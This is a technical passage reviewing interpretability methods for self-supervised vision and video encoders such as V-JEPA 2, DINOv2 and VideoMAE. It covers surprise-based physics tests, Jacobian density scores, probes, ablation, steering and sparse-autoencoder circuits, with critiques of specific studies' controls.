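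The main-set scores are the best from several settings. On the held-out set, V-JEPA 2 was right on 97 of 172 pairs, within the range expected from guessing. The human figures come from judging single videos, which is harder than choosing within a pair, so the real gap between human and model performance is larger.

Limited memory explains part of the failure. V-JEPA did best with a window of less than three seconds, although the videos last about ten, so the frames showing an object have often left the window before the object should reappear. But V-JEPA 2 did best with an eight-second window and scored only slightly higher.

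Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, performed at chance on IntPhys when Bordes and colleagues measured its prediction error in pixels, but reached about 85 per cent when they measured the error in its autoencoder's codes. In pixels, error from unpredictable visual detail probably hides the effect of the impossible event. VideoMAE's low score in the original comparison may therefore be partly due to measuring its error in pixels, so it is weak evidence that training on pixels teaches a model nothing about physics.

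Later results are no more encouraging. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2. A V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of internet video scored 54 per cent, although it had exceeded 70 per cent on every property in the earlier IntPhys benchmark. *Time-JEPA* (2026) added training on physical time series and reached 57.8 per cent on 2,048 GRASP pairs, 2.2 percentage points above a matched control.

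### What a surprise score leaves unknown

Surprise adds up prediction errors over all the tokens in a window, and a benchmark score may combine thousands of windows, so the total doesn't identify the variable responsible. For example, some videos in InfLevel-lab can be judged only by someone who has seen an earlier clip, such as one showing whether a cup has a bottom. Garrido and colleagues relabelled these videos as if every cup were normal. Accuracy rose for V-JEPA, but also for untrained networks. In the videos newly labelled "impossible", an object fell through the cup and bounced on the table, which is hard to predict whether or not a model has learned about cups.

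Plotting the error over time can expose such problems. In one simple IntPhys 2 scene, V-JEPA's surprise rose when a ball entered and accelerated, but it was no higher in the impossible videos than in the possible ones when the ball should have reappeared. Su and colleagues also found nearly identical curves for possible and impossible videos, even in a pair that every model classified correctly, so small fluctuations could have decided the result. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) makes the same objection to averages and measures surprise by location, which shows whether the error is near the violation.

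As with an attribution map, the location of an error doesn't show which property caused it, so the analyst also needs videos that change one property at a time, including changes that are rare but possible. Results also depend on the layer. Joseph and colleagues got better results on a surprise test from V-JEPA 2's middle layers than from its last ones.

A low surprise score is just as ambiguous, because the predictor may have failed to use information that the encoder provides, or the encoder may have discarded it. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) trained linear probes on V-JEPA 2's representations of IntPhys 2 videos. The probes distinguished possible from impossible events about 58 per cent of the time, but identified a video's visual appearance from four options about 98 per cent of the time. The first result shows that some information about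 whether an event is possible is accessible. The paper treats whether prediction error detects violations as a separate question.

### Density from the Jacobian

The encoder's derivatives can be used to estimate how typical an input is of the training data. *Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) bases this on the part of training that prevents collapse, which pushes the representations towards a spread-out distribution, ideally a Gaussian. Some kinds of image are more common than others, so to even them out, the encoder has to stretch the regions of image space where images are common and compress those where they are rare. The amount of stretching around an image, which the derivatives measure, therefore depends on how common such images are.

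Suppose an image consists of two numbers, $x_1$ between 0 and 2 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. Of all images, 80 per cent lie evenly in the left half ($x_1 < 1$) and 20 per cent evenly in the right. This encoder spreads them evenly over a square with sides of length 1:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} (0.8\,x_1,\; x_2) & \text{if } x_1 < 1 \\ (0.8 + 0.2\,(x_1 - 1),\; x_2) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The singular values $\sigma_k$ of the encoder's Jacobian $J_f(x)$ give the amount of stretching at $x$ along perpendicular directions. They are 0.8 and 1 in the left half, and 0.2 and 1 in the right. Their products, 0.8 and 0.2, are exactly the densities of images in the two halves. Balestriero and colleagues take the logarithm of the product and call it the JEPA-SCORE:

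$$\text{JEPA-SCORE}(x) = \sum_k \log \sigma_k\big(J_f(x)\big)$$

The left half scores −0.22 and the right half −1.61.

With a Gaussian target, the exact formula has another term for the probability density of the output vector. Balestriero and colleagues omit it because a high-dimensional Gaussian is close to uniform on a sphere. However, for an exactly Gaussian output with 1,024 dimensions, the log of that density still has a standard deviation of about 23, so including the term would be safer when comparing images whose scores are close.

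The theorem also assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss, which real encoders only approximate. When several inputs share a vector, the stretching constrains only their combined density, so the density it implies can be too high for one input and too low for another.

On artificial data with a known density, the score's correlation with the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94 across 16 combinations of input size and sample size. The tests on existing encoders were mostly qualitative. DINOv2, MetaCLIP (a CLIP-type model) and two I-JEPA models ranked similar photographs as most and least typical within one ImageNet class. In bird classes, birds in flight scored high and perched birds low. Handwritten digits and pictures of galaxies scored below ImageNet photographs, especially with encoders trained on larger datasets.

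Simplicity could explain the birds' scores, since a bird in flight often has plain sky behind it. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) applies Jacobian scores to DINOv2, I-JEPA and other networks not designed to estimate density, and interprets the scores only as rankings. But simplicity alone can't explain the low scores for digits on a plain background. Comparing photographs of similar complexity that differ in how common they are in the training data would test the density claim more directly.

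A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a vector of 1,024 numbers has a Jacobian with about 154 million entries. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) describes the exact calculation as impractical in procedures that repeat it many times. The logarithm also makes the score sensitive to directions that the encoder barely uses, because halving the smallest singular value lowers the score as much as halving the largest.

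The score is a single number that attribution methods can explain. *LeCellModel* (2026) applies this to gene-expression data. It compares cells only with others of the same type, interprets the score as a measure of how typical a cell is, and computes the score's gradient to find which genes make a cell unusual.

### Several possible futures

Surprise has a further problem when more than one outcome is normal. For example, a ball may be equally likely to go left or right at a fork, with a single coordinate representing its position afterwards as −1 or +1. Like a decoder that returns a single image, a deterministic predictor minimises its expected squared error by predicting the average, 0. The surprise is then 1 whichever way the ball goes, but it would be zero if the ball passed straight through the wall between the two paths and ended at 0. With the absolute error that V-JEPA uses, every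 prediction from −1 to +1 has the same expected error, so training doesn't favour the real outcomes over the values between them.

Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, give the predictor an extra random input $z$, a vector of 128 numbers. During training, one small network infers a distribution $q$ for $z$ from both the context and the hidden target. Another, $p$, has to produce a similar distribution from the context alone. If $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the representations of context and target, the loss is

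$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\,\|s_y - g(s_x, z)\|^2 + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid s_x, s_y)\,\|\,p(z \mid s_x)\big)$$

where $g$ is the predictor and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $q$ is from $p$. Without the second term, $z$ could simply carry the answer to the predictor.

After training, the analyst draws several values of $z$ from $p$ and gets a prediction from each. At the fork, some could be near −1 and others near +1, and their spread would measure the uncertainty. In tests on images, the spread was larger where the prediction error was larger, and the samples represented different plausible contents for the hidden region. The encoder also did slightly better than a matched I-JEPA, although the main benchmark results come from single training runs. The predictions are still vectors, so recognising one as a pedestrian and another as a fire hydrant requires another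 tool, such as a search for the nearest real patches.

For sequences, Huang's *VJEPA* (2026), which is not Meta's V-JEPA, predicts a distribution over future representations. An analyst can sample from this distribution to obtain credible intervals. Huang's experiment uses a small linear system with distracting noise, so it provides little evidence about real video. Neither of these models reconstructs its input, unlike Gögl and Yau's Var-JEPA.

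### Checking a world model's predictions

A world model predicts how a scene will change when an agent acts. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained a 15-million-parameter world model on recordings from simulated environments. Its encoder reduces each frame to a vector of 192 numbers, and its predictor computes the next vector from recent ones and the agent's actions. The loss combines the squared prediction error with *LeJEPA*'s Gaussian penalty.

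To plan, the program encodes the current frame and a picture of the goal. It tries 300 random action sequences, predicts where each would lead after five steps, and scores the result by

$$\text{cost} = \|\hat{z}_5 - z_{\text{goal}}\|^2$$

where $\hat{z}_5$ is the final predicted vector. It keeps the best 30 sequences, samples new ones around them, and repeats. Planning takes less than a second and is up to 48 times as fast as with DINO-WM, a world model built on DINOv2. LeWorldModel beat DINO-WM at pushing a T-shaped block into position, which shows that its predictions and distances are good enough for that task. It did worse in the simplest environment, where an agent walks between two rooms.

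The simulator records the true state of the scene, which provides exact values for checking the probes. In the block-pushing task, a linear probe's estimates of the block's position had a correlation of 0.99 with the true values. In a robot-arm task, the correlation for the gripper's rotation was only 0.12, and 0.21 with a larger probe. The corresponding correlations for DINO-WM were 0.83 and 0.92, so the rotation was visible in the images.

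Maes and colleagues also found that surprise rose significantly in all three environments tested when objects were moved abruptly to random places, but not when an object's colour changed. They interpret this as greater sensitivity to physical than to visual changes. But the encoder might represent colour only weakly, which a colour probe could test. A predictor that repeated the last vector would also have a large error when an object jumped, so running one as a control would show how much of the surprise depends on learned dynamics.

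The blog post *Probing LeWM*, by anthonyprinaldi, describes an independent test in which a red rectangle slid across the frames of the block-pushing task. The model's surprise score rose when the rectangle appeared and returned to normal after it left. A sliding rectangle breaks no law of physics, so the score also responds to things that are merely unfamiliar, which is another reason to interpret it cautiously.

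The same post compared longer predictions with the encodings of the frames that actually followed. The cosine distance grew from about 0.1 after one step to 0.8 after ten. Two unrelated frames would be about 1 apart under the Gaussian distribution used as the training target, so little of the ten-step prediction was still correct. Replacing the real actions with actions from other recordings clearly worsened predictions over the first five steps but made almost no difference by the tenth. The planner's five-step horizon therefore seems well chosen, and Maes and colleagues list short horizons among the model's limitations.

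Cosine distance still doesn't show what the prediction got wrong. To find out, an analyst could train a probe on encoded frames to estimate the block's position, apply it to the predicted vectors, and compare its estimates with the simulator's record. If the estimates stay accurate while the cosine distance grows, the errors lie in something else that the vectors represent.

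## Intervening on an encoder and measuring the effect

A probe can show that a representation encodes a property, such as an object's speed, but not that anything uses this information. To test whether something does, an analyst changes the representation while the model runs and looks for an effect. The analyst can remove part of the representation, which is called ablation, or push it in a chosen direction, which is called steering.

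### Information that goes unused

The residual stream carries most of a token's contents to the next layer whether or not later layers use them. Information can therefore reach the output, where a probe finds it, without affecting anything else.

Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, traced information about playback speed from a frozen V-JEPA encoder into an attached language model. Each of 540 test items showed the same clip twice, and the task was to say whether one copy played faster than the other, slower, or at the same speed. A linear probe on the encoder's vectors was right 86.7 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent by chance. A probe on the output of the small network connecting the encoder to the language model was right 83.5 per cent of the time, but the language model's own answers were right only 33.7 per cent of the time.

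The researchers then trained another language model on the same encoder. About 6 per cent of its training examples were questions that could be answered only from the change in a video. This model scored 92.8 per cent. The first model had also received the information about speed, but the captions and ordinary questions in its training had not required using it.

An encoder's later layers, its predictor (if it has one) and any model built on top could each use a property or not, so the analyst has to say which of them a claim is about.

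### What to measure after an ablation

The usual ablation removes one direction. If $u$ is a direction of length 1, each vector $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

The analyst then needs a yardstick for the effect, and there are four common ones.

| Yardstick | What a large effect shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors in later layers | The change reaches those layers | What the change means, and whether it matters for any task |
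| A probe's score | The property is harder for that probe to read | Whether the encoder uses the property |
| A downstream model's accuracy | That model depends on what the ablation removed | Whether other downstream models do |
| A JEPA's prediction error | The predictor depends on what the ablation removed | Whether the loss matters to users, who normally discard the predictor |

Each measurement needs a control, because removing anything from the encoder's vectors may reduce accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the eight directions along which the vectors moved most when a video played at twice the speed, and removed them. On new combinations of speeds, the accuracy of the language model that had learned to use speed fell from 98.9 to 65.7 per cent. As a control, they removed a random set of directions that accounted for 16.2 per cent of the vectors' squared length, close to the 16.6 per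 cent for the speed directions, and accuracy fell only to 97.2 per cent. Another set of 24 random directions would have been a weak control, because it accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the squared length.

They also removed the directions for speed, reversal and mirroring from the language model that had never learned to use speed. Its accuracy barely changed, from 49.1 to 50.2 per cent, so the same encoder information mattered to only one of the two language models.

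Another kind of ablation replaces whole vectors with an average. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) does this in a model that answers questions about diagrams. It replaces vectors at the positions where probes worked best, does the same at random positions, and compares the drops in answer accuracy.

Prediction error is the measure closest to a JEPA's training objective, but only when it is computed with the original predictor. Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor on each layer of V-JEPA 2 and measured how well its prediction error identified impossible videos. Even the predictor trained on layer 0 did well, although probes on that layer did poorly. The new predictor had probably learned to compute what the layer lacked.

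### Comparing two ablations by their output

The encoder's output is convenient for comparing interventions because it requires no labels or second model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) uses it to test whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different random seeds find features with the same effect.

Li subtracted one feature's contribution from every token in a layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change in the output, $\delta$. Ablating the matching feature from a second SAE gave another change, $\delta'$. The error, summed over 500 images, is

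$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. For example, a pair would barely pass if the second change were in the same direction as the first but half its size.

The share of pairs that passed was 12 per cent at layer 6 of DINOv2's 12 layers. At layer 11, it was 41 per cent for SigLIP, and 70 per cent for DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. When Li shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

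Two features can point the same way but respond to different patches. Let $c$ be the cosine between their directions, $\rho$ the cosine between their activations across all tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. At the layer where the ablation happens, the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

If $r = 1$ and $c = 0.95$, the error is 0.195 when $\rho$ is 0.95, but 0.48 when $\rho$ is 0.8. This calculation doesn't use the later layers, but its prediction was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. One wrong prediction persisted on new images, where the error was 0.178 at the edited layer and 0.451 at the output, so later layers can amplify a small difference.

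Colin and colleagues use a cosine of 0.5 as the threshold for a stable feature, which is too lenient by Li's test. In the three main settings, pairs of features passed only if the cosine exceeded 0.7 for both their directions and the weights that detect them. Even when both cosines exceeded 0.7, 208 of 512 pairs failed at layer 6 of DINOv2. An analyst who plans to edit an encoder with a feature should therefore compare effects as well as directions.

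### When a probe-based yardstick is circular

An analyst learns almost nothing by ablating the direction a probe reads and then scoring the same probe. Sanghavi (2026) did this in *From Edges to Depth* with a vision transformer trained on labelled images. A linear probe at layer 8 predicted each patch's distance from the camera with an average error of 0.88 metres. Removing the probe's direction raised the error to 1.60 metres, while removing random directions changed it only to 0.87.

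This pattern follows from the algebra. The probe predicts $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ is its list of weights. After the ablation, $w \cdot h'$ is zero, so the probe predicts the same distance, $b$, for every patch. A random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to $w$, so removing it hardly changes the prediction. The same would happen with a property that the network never uses.

Sanghavi also removed the direction gradually and took the smooth rise in error as evidence against circularity. But removing a fraction $\alpha$ changes the prediction to $(1 - \alpha)\, w \cdot h + b$, which varies smoothly with $\alpha$ for any probe. Sanghavi writes in the discussion that the random directions rule out circularity, but concedes, more accurately, in the limitations that the experiment shows only that the direction matters to the probe.

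Training a new probe after the ablation is more informative, because it shows whether the property is still readable from other directions. But it doesn't test whether the encoder uses the property. To test that, the analyst has to measure the effect after the change has passed through part of the network.

In the second experiment, Sanghavi took pairs of photographs with very different depths and replaced only the depth component of one photograph's vectors with the other's. Sanghavi then ran the next layers and measured the effect with separate probes trained for those layers. After a swap at layer 8, 76 per cent of the effect remained at layer 9 and 18 per cent at layer 12. After a swap at layer 1, only 12 per cent remained at layer 2.

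Sanghavi concludes that each layer partly recomputes depth, but the decay could have a simpler cause. The residual stream would carry the swapped component forward even if no later layer responded to it, and a later probe would miss part of that component if the probe's weights pointed in a different direction from it. To tell these explanations apart, the analyst could add the same change directly to layer 12's vectors and compare the layer 12 probe's response with its response after the swap at layer 8. Only the difference between the two responses comes from the layers in between.

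### Where physical information appears in V-JEPA 2

The most detailed study of this kind for video is *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph et al., ICML 2026). The researchers first trained probes on every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 to tell possible from impossible videos in IntPhys, the set of simulated scenes also used to measure surprise.

Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent in the early layers, then rose sharply to about 85 to 95 per cent roughly a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle third and declined towards the output. The researchers call the depth of this rise the Physics Emergence Zone. Probes that detected shuffled frames showed a similar rise, but probes for counting objects, classifying ImageNet photographs and recognising everyday actions did not.

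The zone's name is slightly too strong. An impossible IntPhys video differs from its matching possible video starting at a single moment, when an object vanishes, changes shape or reverses course. Shuffled frames also create sudden breaks, so the zone may be where V-JEPA 2 starts to register discontinuities in general. Linear probes on V-JEPA 2 also did much worse on the harder IntPhys 2 videos.

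To examine physical quantities separately, Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 short videos of a ball rolling in eight directions, at seven speeds and from seven starting points. They rendered another 280 of a ball accelerating. Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers. Each token covers two consecutive frames, so some evidence of speed is available almost immediately. Probes could not reliably read direction until the emergence zone.

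The main change in the zone is how information about direction is spread across the patches. Before the zone, a probe that averages all the patches can already estimate direction moderately well, but no single patch contains enough information to do so. In the 24-layer model, individual patches begin to encode direction between layers 7 and 8. At about the same depth, a probe trained on one half of the frame begins to work on the other half.

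### Whether the two abilities share a representation

Direction and the possible-impossible distinction appear at the same depth, so one might depend on the other. Joseph and colleagues built a subspace from the probe weights for each and measured the angles between the subspaces. An angle of 0 degrees would mean that the subspaces share an axis, and 90 degrees that they are orthogonal. The average angle between the direction and possible-impossible subspaces was 69 to 75 degrees over most of the depth after the transition. For speed, it was 80 to 83 degrees.

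These angles are about what chance would produce. A random subspace with $k$ of a representation's $d$ dimensions captures, on average, a share $k/d$ of any other subspace. At layer 8, the direction subspace had 136 of 1,024 dimensions, so the expected share was 13.3 per cent, and the measured share was 12.9 per cent. In the last four layers the angle fell to about 52 degrees, but only because the direction subspace was larger there, at 400 dimensions.

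The researchers conclude that V-JEPA 2 doesn't reuse motion direction to judge whether a video is possible. The angles between the subspaces for motion direction and possibility don't rule out reuse, because a later layer could compare the ball's direction at two moments and encode a sudden reversal in a perpendicular subspace. Removing motion direction at layer 8 and retraining the possible-impossible probe at layer 12 would test whether the judgment depends on motion direction.

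### Suppressing local attention

At the emergence zone, some attention heads concentrate on tokens that are close together in space and time, while others still attend to distant ones. To test whether the local connections matter, Joseph and colleagues set the attention weights between nearby tokens to zero in those layers and rescaled the remaining weights. They measured the effect with probes for direction, possible versus impossible videos, and ImageNet categories. A time step in the table is two frames.

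| Attention removed | Direction ($R^2$) | Possible or impossible (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |
| Within 13 patches and 6 time steps | Below 0 | 50.8 | 11.2 |

The fourth row is the best evidence in the study that a particular mechanism matters. Direction almost disappeared, while object recognition lost only 0.6 points, so the suppression had not broadly damaged the representation. This selectivity holds only for fairly small neighbourhoods; in the last row, ImageNet accuracy fell by two thirds.

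Joseph and colleagues see local attention as a mechanism that both physical tasks share, though the two tasks depend on it in different ways. Removing attention within three time steps reduced the possible-impossible probe almost to chance but left the direction probe at 0.83. The combined suppression in the fourth row nearly eliminated direction, but the possible-impossible probe still scored 61.7 per cent. Suppressing the heads one at a time would show whether the same heads serve both tasks.

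The comparison also lacks a condition that removes the same number of connections between distant tokens, which would show whether nearness is what matters. $R^2$ can fall below zero when a probe is applied to vectors unlike those it was fitted to, so an analyst should retrain the probes after such an intervention before concluding that the information is gone.

### Counting directions by removing them

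Joseph and colleagues also asked how many dimensions V-JEPA 2 uses for the direction of motion. Their method is iterative removal:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe reads from every vector.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until the newest probe does little better than chance.

Direction took about 40 to 50 rounds at the emergence zone and up to 80 near the output. The researchers infer that V-JEPA 2 represents direction in many dimensions, unlike a physics simulator, which would store it in one or two numbers.

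The count shows redundancy, in that many different combinations of coordinates can reveal direction, but it doesn't show that dozens of dimensions are necessary. Each probe predicts two numbers, the sine and cosine of the angle. Let $C$ be the 1,024 × 2 table of covariances between the vector's coordinates and these two numbers. Removing just the two dimensions spanned by the columns of $C$ makes every covariance zero, and no linear regression on the same data can then do better than guessing the average. LEACE, a 2023 method that Sanghavi suggests for more thorough ablation, builds on this fact.

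Iterative removal takes longer because a probe's weights generally don't point along the columns of $C$. They also compensate for correlations between coordinates, and they are poorly determined when there are fewer videos than coordinates, as here. Each round therefore removes only part of the signal, and the next probe scales up the rest.

### Steering the direction of motion

Many neurons around the emergence zone respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion, and their preferred directions cover the full circle. Changing only this circular pattern did not steer the direction effectively, so Joseph and colleagues steered with the probes from iterative removal. They kept the part of each vector outside the probes' subspace and solved for new coordinates within the subspace that would make all the probes output a chosen angle.

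The main text reports an error of less than 0.5 degrees when steering with all the probe directions, and more than 80 degrees when steering with one. An error that small would be expected if it was measured with the steering probes themselves, because the procedure chooses the coordinates to satisfy them. The appendix describes a stricter test that measured the result with a probe trained on separate videos. The average distance between that probe's reading and the target fell from 82.9 degrees without steering to 11.9 degrees with 20 steering probes, but stayed above 50 degrees with one to five.

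The second probe shows that the edit changed more than the readings of the probes used to design it. But the researchers applied this probe at layer 8, the same layer they edited, before the vectors had passed through any later layers. The experiment therefore can't show that V-JEPA 2 uses direction. To test causal control, the experiment's stated purpose, the researchers could have run the remaining layers and applied a probe near the output, or measured how the predictor's forecast of the ball's position changed.

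The comparison with language models is also weaker than it looks. Joseph and colleagues write in the ICML abstract that orders of magnitude more dimensions are needed than in language models, where one direction is often enough. But researchers often steer language models along the difference between the average vectors for two kinds of text, which is a covariance direction like the columns of $C$ rather than a probe's weights. Steering V-JEPA 2 along the columns of $C$ would be a fairer comparison.

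### A second study of direction in V-JEPA 2

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* (2026) examined motion direction in the same 24-layer model with 400 synthetic clips. It used probes and differences between average vectors to find a subspace for direction, then compared three kinds of intervention with four matched controls. Ablating the subspace at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of ablating random directions. The ratio was 54 in a larger V-JEPA 2 but 5.3 on real videos, where the effect was therefore much less specific to the subspace. Such a ratio can be large even when ablating the subspace has a small effect, if ablating random directions has almost none.

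Both studies found that direction is easy to read from V-JEPA 2 by about a third of its depth and is spread over many dimensions. They differ on how early it appears. In the second study, a probe identified the direction 96 per cent of the time at layer 4 and every time by layer 7. The difference may come from the tasks, since choosing among eight directions requires less precision than predicting an angle. Joseph and colleagues had also found some direction information in early layers when they used averaged probes. The late appearance of direction is therefore best understood as a finding about individual patches.

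The studies also report very different numbers of dimensions for direction. At layer 7, Joseph and colleagues' removal procedure found 78, while the other study's subspace has about 584, or 57 per cent of the representation. These numbers depend so much on the method that neither should be treated as the size of V-JEPA 2's representation of direction.

The second study calls direction a causally functional variable. This is compatible with Joseph and colleagues' argument against compact state variables, because direction is spread over more than half the dimensions and so isn't compact. The second study also found that subspaces with a moderate alignment score of 0.35 could retain 99 per cent of the causal effect. Geometric alignment can therefore understate how similar two subspaces are in their effects. Li found that it can also overstate the similarity of two features.

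### What a pixel-trained encoder shares

The sharp rise in possible-impossible accuracy doesn't require latent prediction, because the largest version of the pixel-trained VideoMAE v2 had the same kind of rise as V-JEPA 2. The smaller versions of VideoMAE v2 did not show it reliably, whereas V-JEPA 2 showed it at every size tested. Joseph and colleagues suggest that model size, the amount of data or the training objective could be responsible. The attention and steering experiments used V-JEPA 2, so it is unclear whether the same mechanism operates in VideoMAE v2.

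The probes also show that the largest VideoMAE v2 encoder contains information that separates possible from impossible IntPhys videos, even though its pixel-prediction error barely separated them in Garrido and colleagues' tests.

Kim and colleagues compared an earlier VideoMAE with V-JEPA 2.1 by reversing or slowing a clip and recording how its vectors moved. If $d$ is this movement, its consistency across videos is

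$$\kappa = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[d]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|d\|^2}$$

which is 1 if every video moves by the same vector and about 0.001 if the movements are random. For slowing, $\kappa$ was 0.63 in VideoMAE and 0.08 in the smaller V-JEPA encoder. For reversal, it was 0.003 and 0.037. A linear probe could tell forward from reversed videos 65.1 per cent of the time with VideoMAE and 80.8 per cent with V-JEPA.

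In this comparison, pixel training was enough to produce a very consistent representation of playback speed, but V-JEPA represented the order of events more clearly. SigLIP, which encodes each frame separately, scored 65.3 per cent on reversal, about the same as VideoMAE. The encoders also differ in training data and other details, so the loss may not be the only cause of these results.

### Circuits built from sparse features

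Ablating features one at a time doesn't show how an encoder builds them from simpler ones. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looks for circuits, small sets of connected features that account for a result. The researchers trained SAEs on every layer of DINOv2, CLIP and a transformer trained with labels, and averaged each feature over all tokens to keep the circuits small.

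The method starts from a number $m$, usually the score for the correct ImageNet class. It selects the features in the last layer that affect $m$ most, then the features in the layer before that affect $m$ through those, and so on back to the first layer. The importance of a connection from feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is approximately

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

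where $u'$ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. In the transformer trained with labels, a circuit for Granny Smith apples began with features for green, added round shapes at layer 6, and reached a feature specific to Granny Smiths at layer 9.

To test a circuit $\mathcal{C}$, the researchers set all other features to their medians and calculated its faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\emptyset)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\emptyset)}$$

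where $m(\emptyset)$ is the score with every feature at its median. The results average over circuits of many sizes.

| Model | Faithfulness (%) | Faithfulness of random circuits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 94.1 | 30.2 |
| DINOv2 | 85.1 | 27.5 |
| CLIP | 82.3 | 27.0 |

These scores are far above chance, but they depend on a correction for noisy gradients. Without it, DINOv2 scored 64.1 and CLIP 52.2. A second measure, the share of the class score lost when the circuit is removed, is less useful because random circuits also scored 78 to 90 per cent, compared with over 99 per cent for the circuits from all three models.

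DINOv2's faithfulness score applies to the encoder and an added classifier together. A different classifier could rely on different features and produce a different circuit. The researchers point out that vision models often lack a clearly defined task, whereas studies of language models can pick one, such as subject-verb agreement.

The same method works without a classifier if $m$ is the activation of a chosen feature. In DINOv2 and CLIP, this produced circuits in which features for lines at different angles combine into a feature for a curve. The researchers also switched off a circuit's features in one layer and measured how much its features in later layers weakened. DINOv2's circuits scored 54.8 per cent on this test, compared with 33.9 per cent for random circuits. The margin is smaller than for faithfulness, but this test measures only activations inside the encoder.

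When an encoder's real application is classification, its accuracy is a good measure of an intervention's effect. The transformer trained with labels partly relied on graffiti to recognise freight cars. For each of seven classes with such shortcuts, the researchers found the misleading feature in the circuit of a single image and removed it. The model's score for telling real examples from images that showed only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 is perfect), while its overall accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent.

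### Changing the object or the background

An analyst can also edit the image instead of the encoder. This avoids creating vectors that no image could produce, a problem that appeared when researchers decoded edited features. *CI-JEPA* (Dutta, Vyas and Roy, 2026) made three edits to photographs of flowers and measured how far each moved the representation. On average, covering the flower's centre moved it by 4.42, which was 1.27 times as far as tinting the background (3.48) and 1.56 times as far as blurring the background (2.83).

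Dutta and colleagues treat this as evidence that the encoder is more sensitive to meaningful changes than to irrelevant ones. However, the edits differ in strength and area, so a stronger tint might have moved the representation further than covering the centre did. The covered patch is also an unnatural object. They acknowledge these problems.

The figures come from a modified I-JEPA with an extra loss for predicting how edits of this kind change the representation. The paper doesn't give the same distances for the unmodified model. A linear classifier on the modified encoder correctly labelled 78.14 per cent of 1,020 validation photographs, compared with 77.55 per cent for the original, a difference of six photographs.

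An analyst could run a fairer version on a downloaded encoder by covering the centre of the flower in one copy of each photograph and an equally large area of background in another, using the same filling for both. Repeating the comparison with the same tint or blur on both areas would show whether the result depends on the kind of edit. Dividing each distance by the typical distance between two photographs of the same species would show whether the shifts are large enough to matter.
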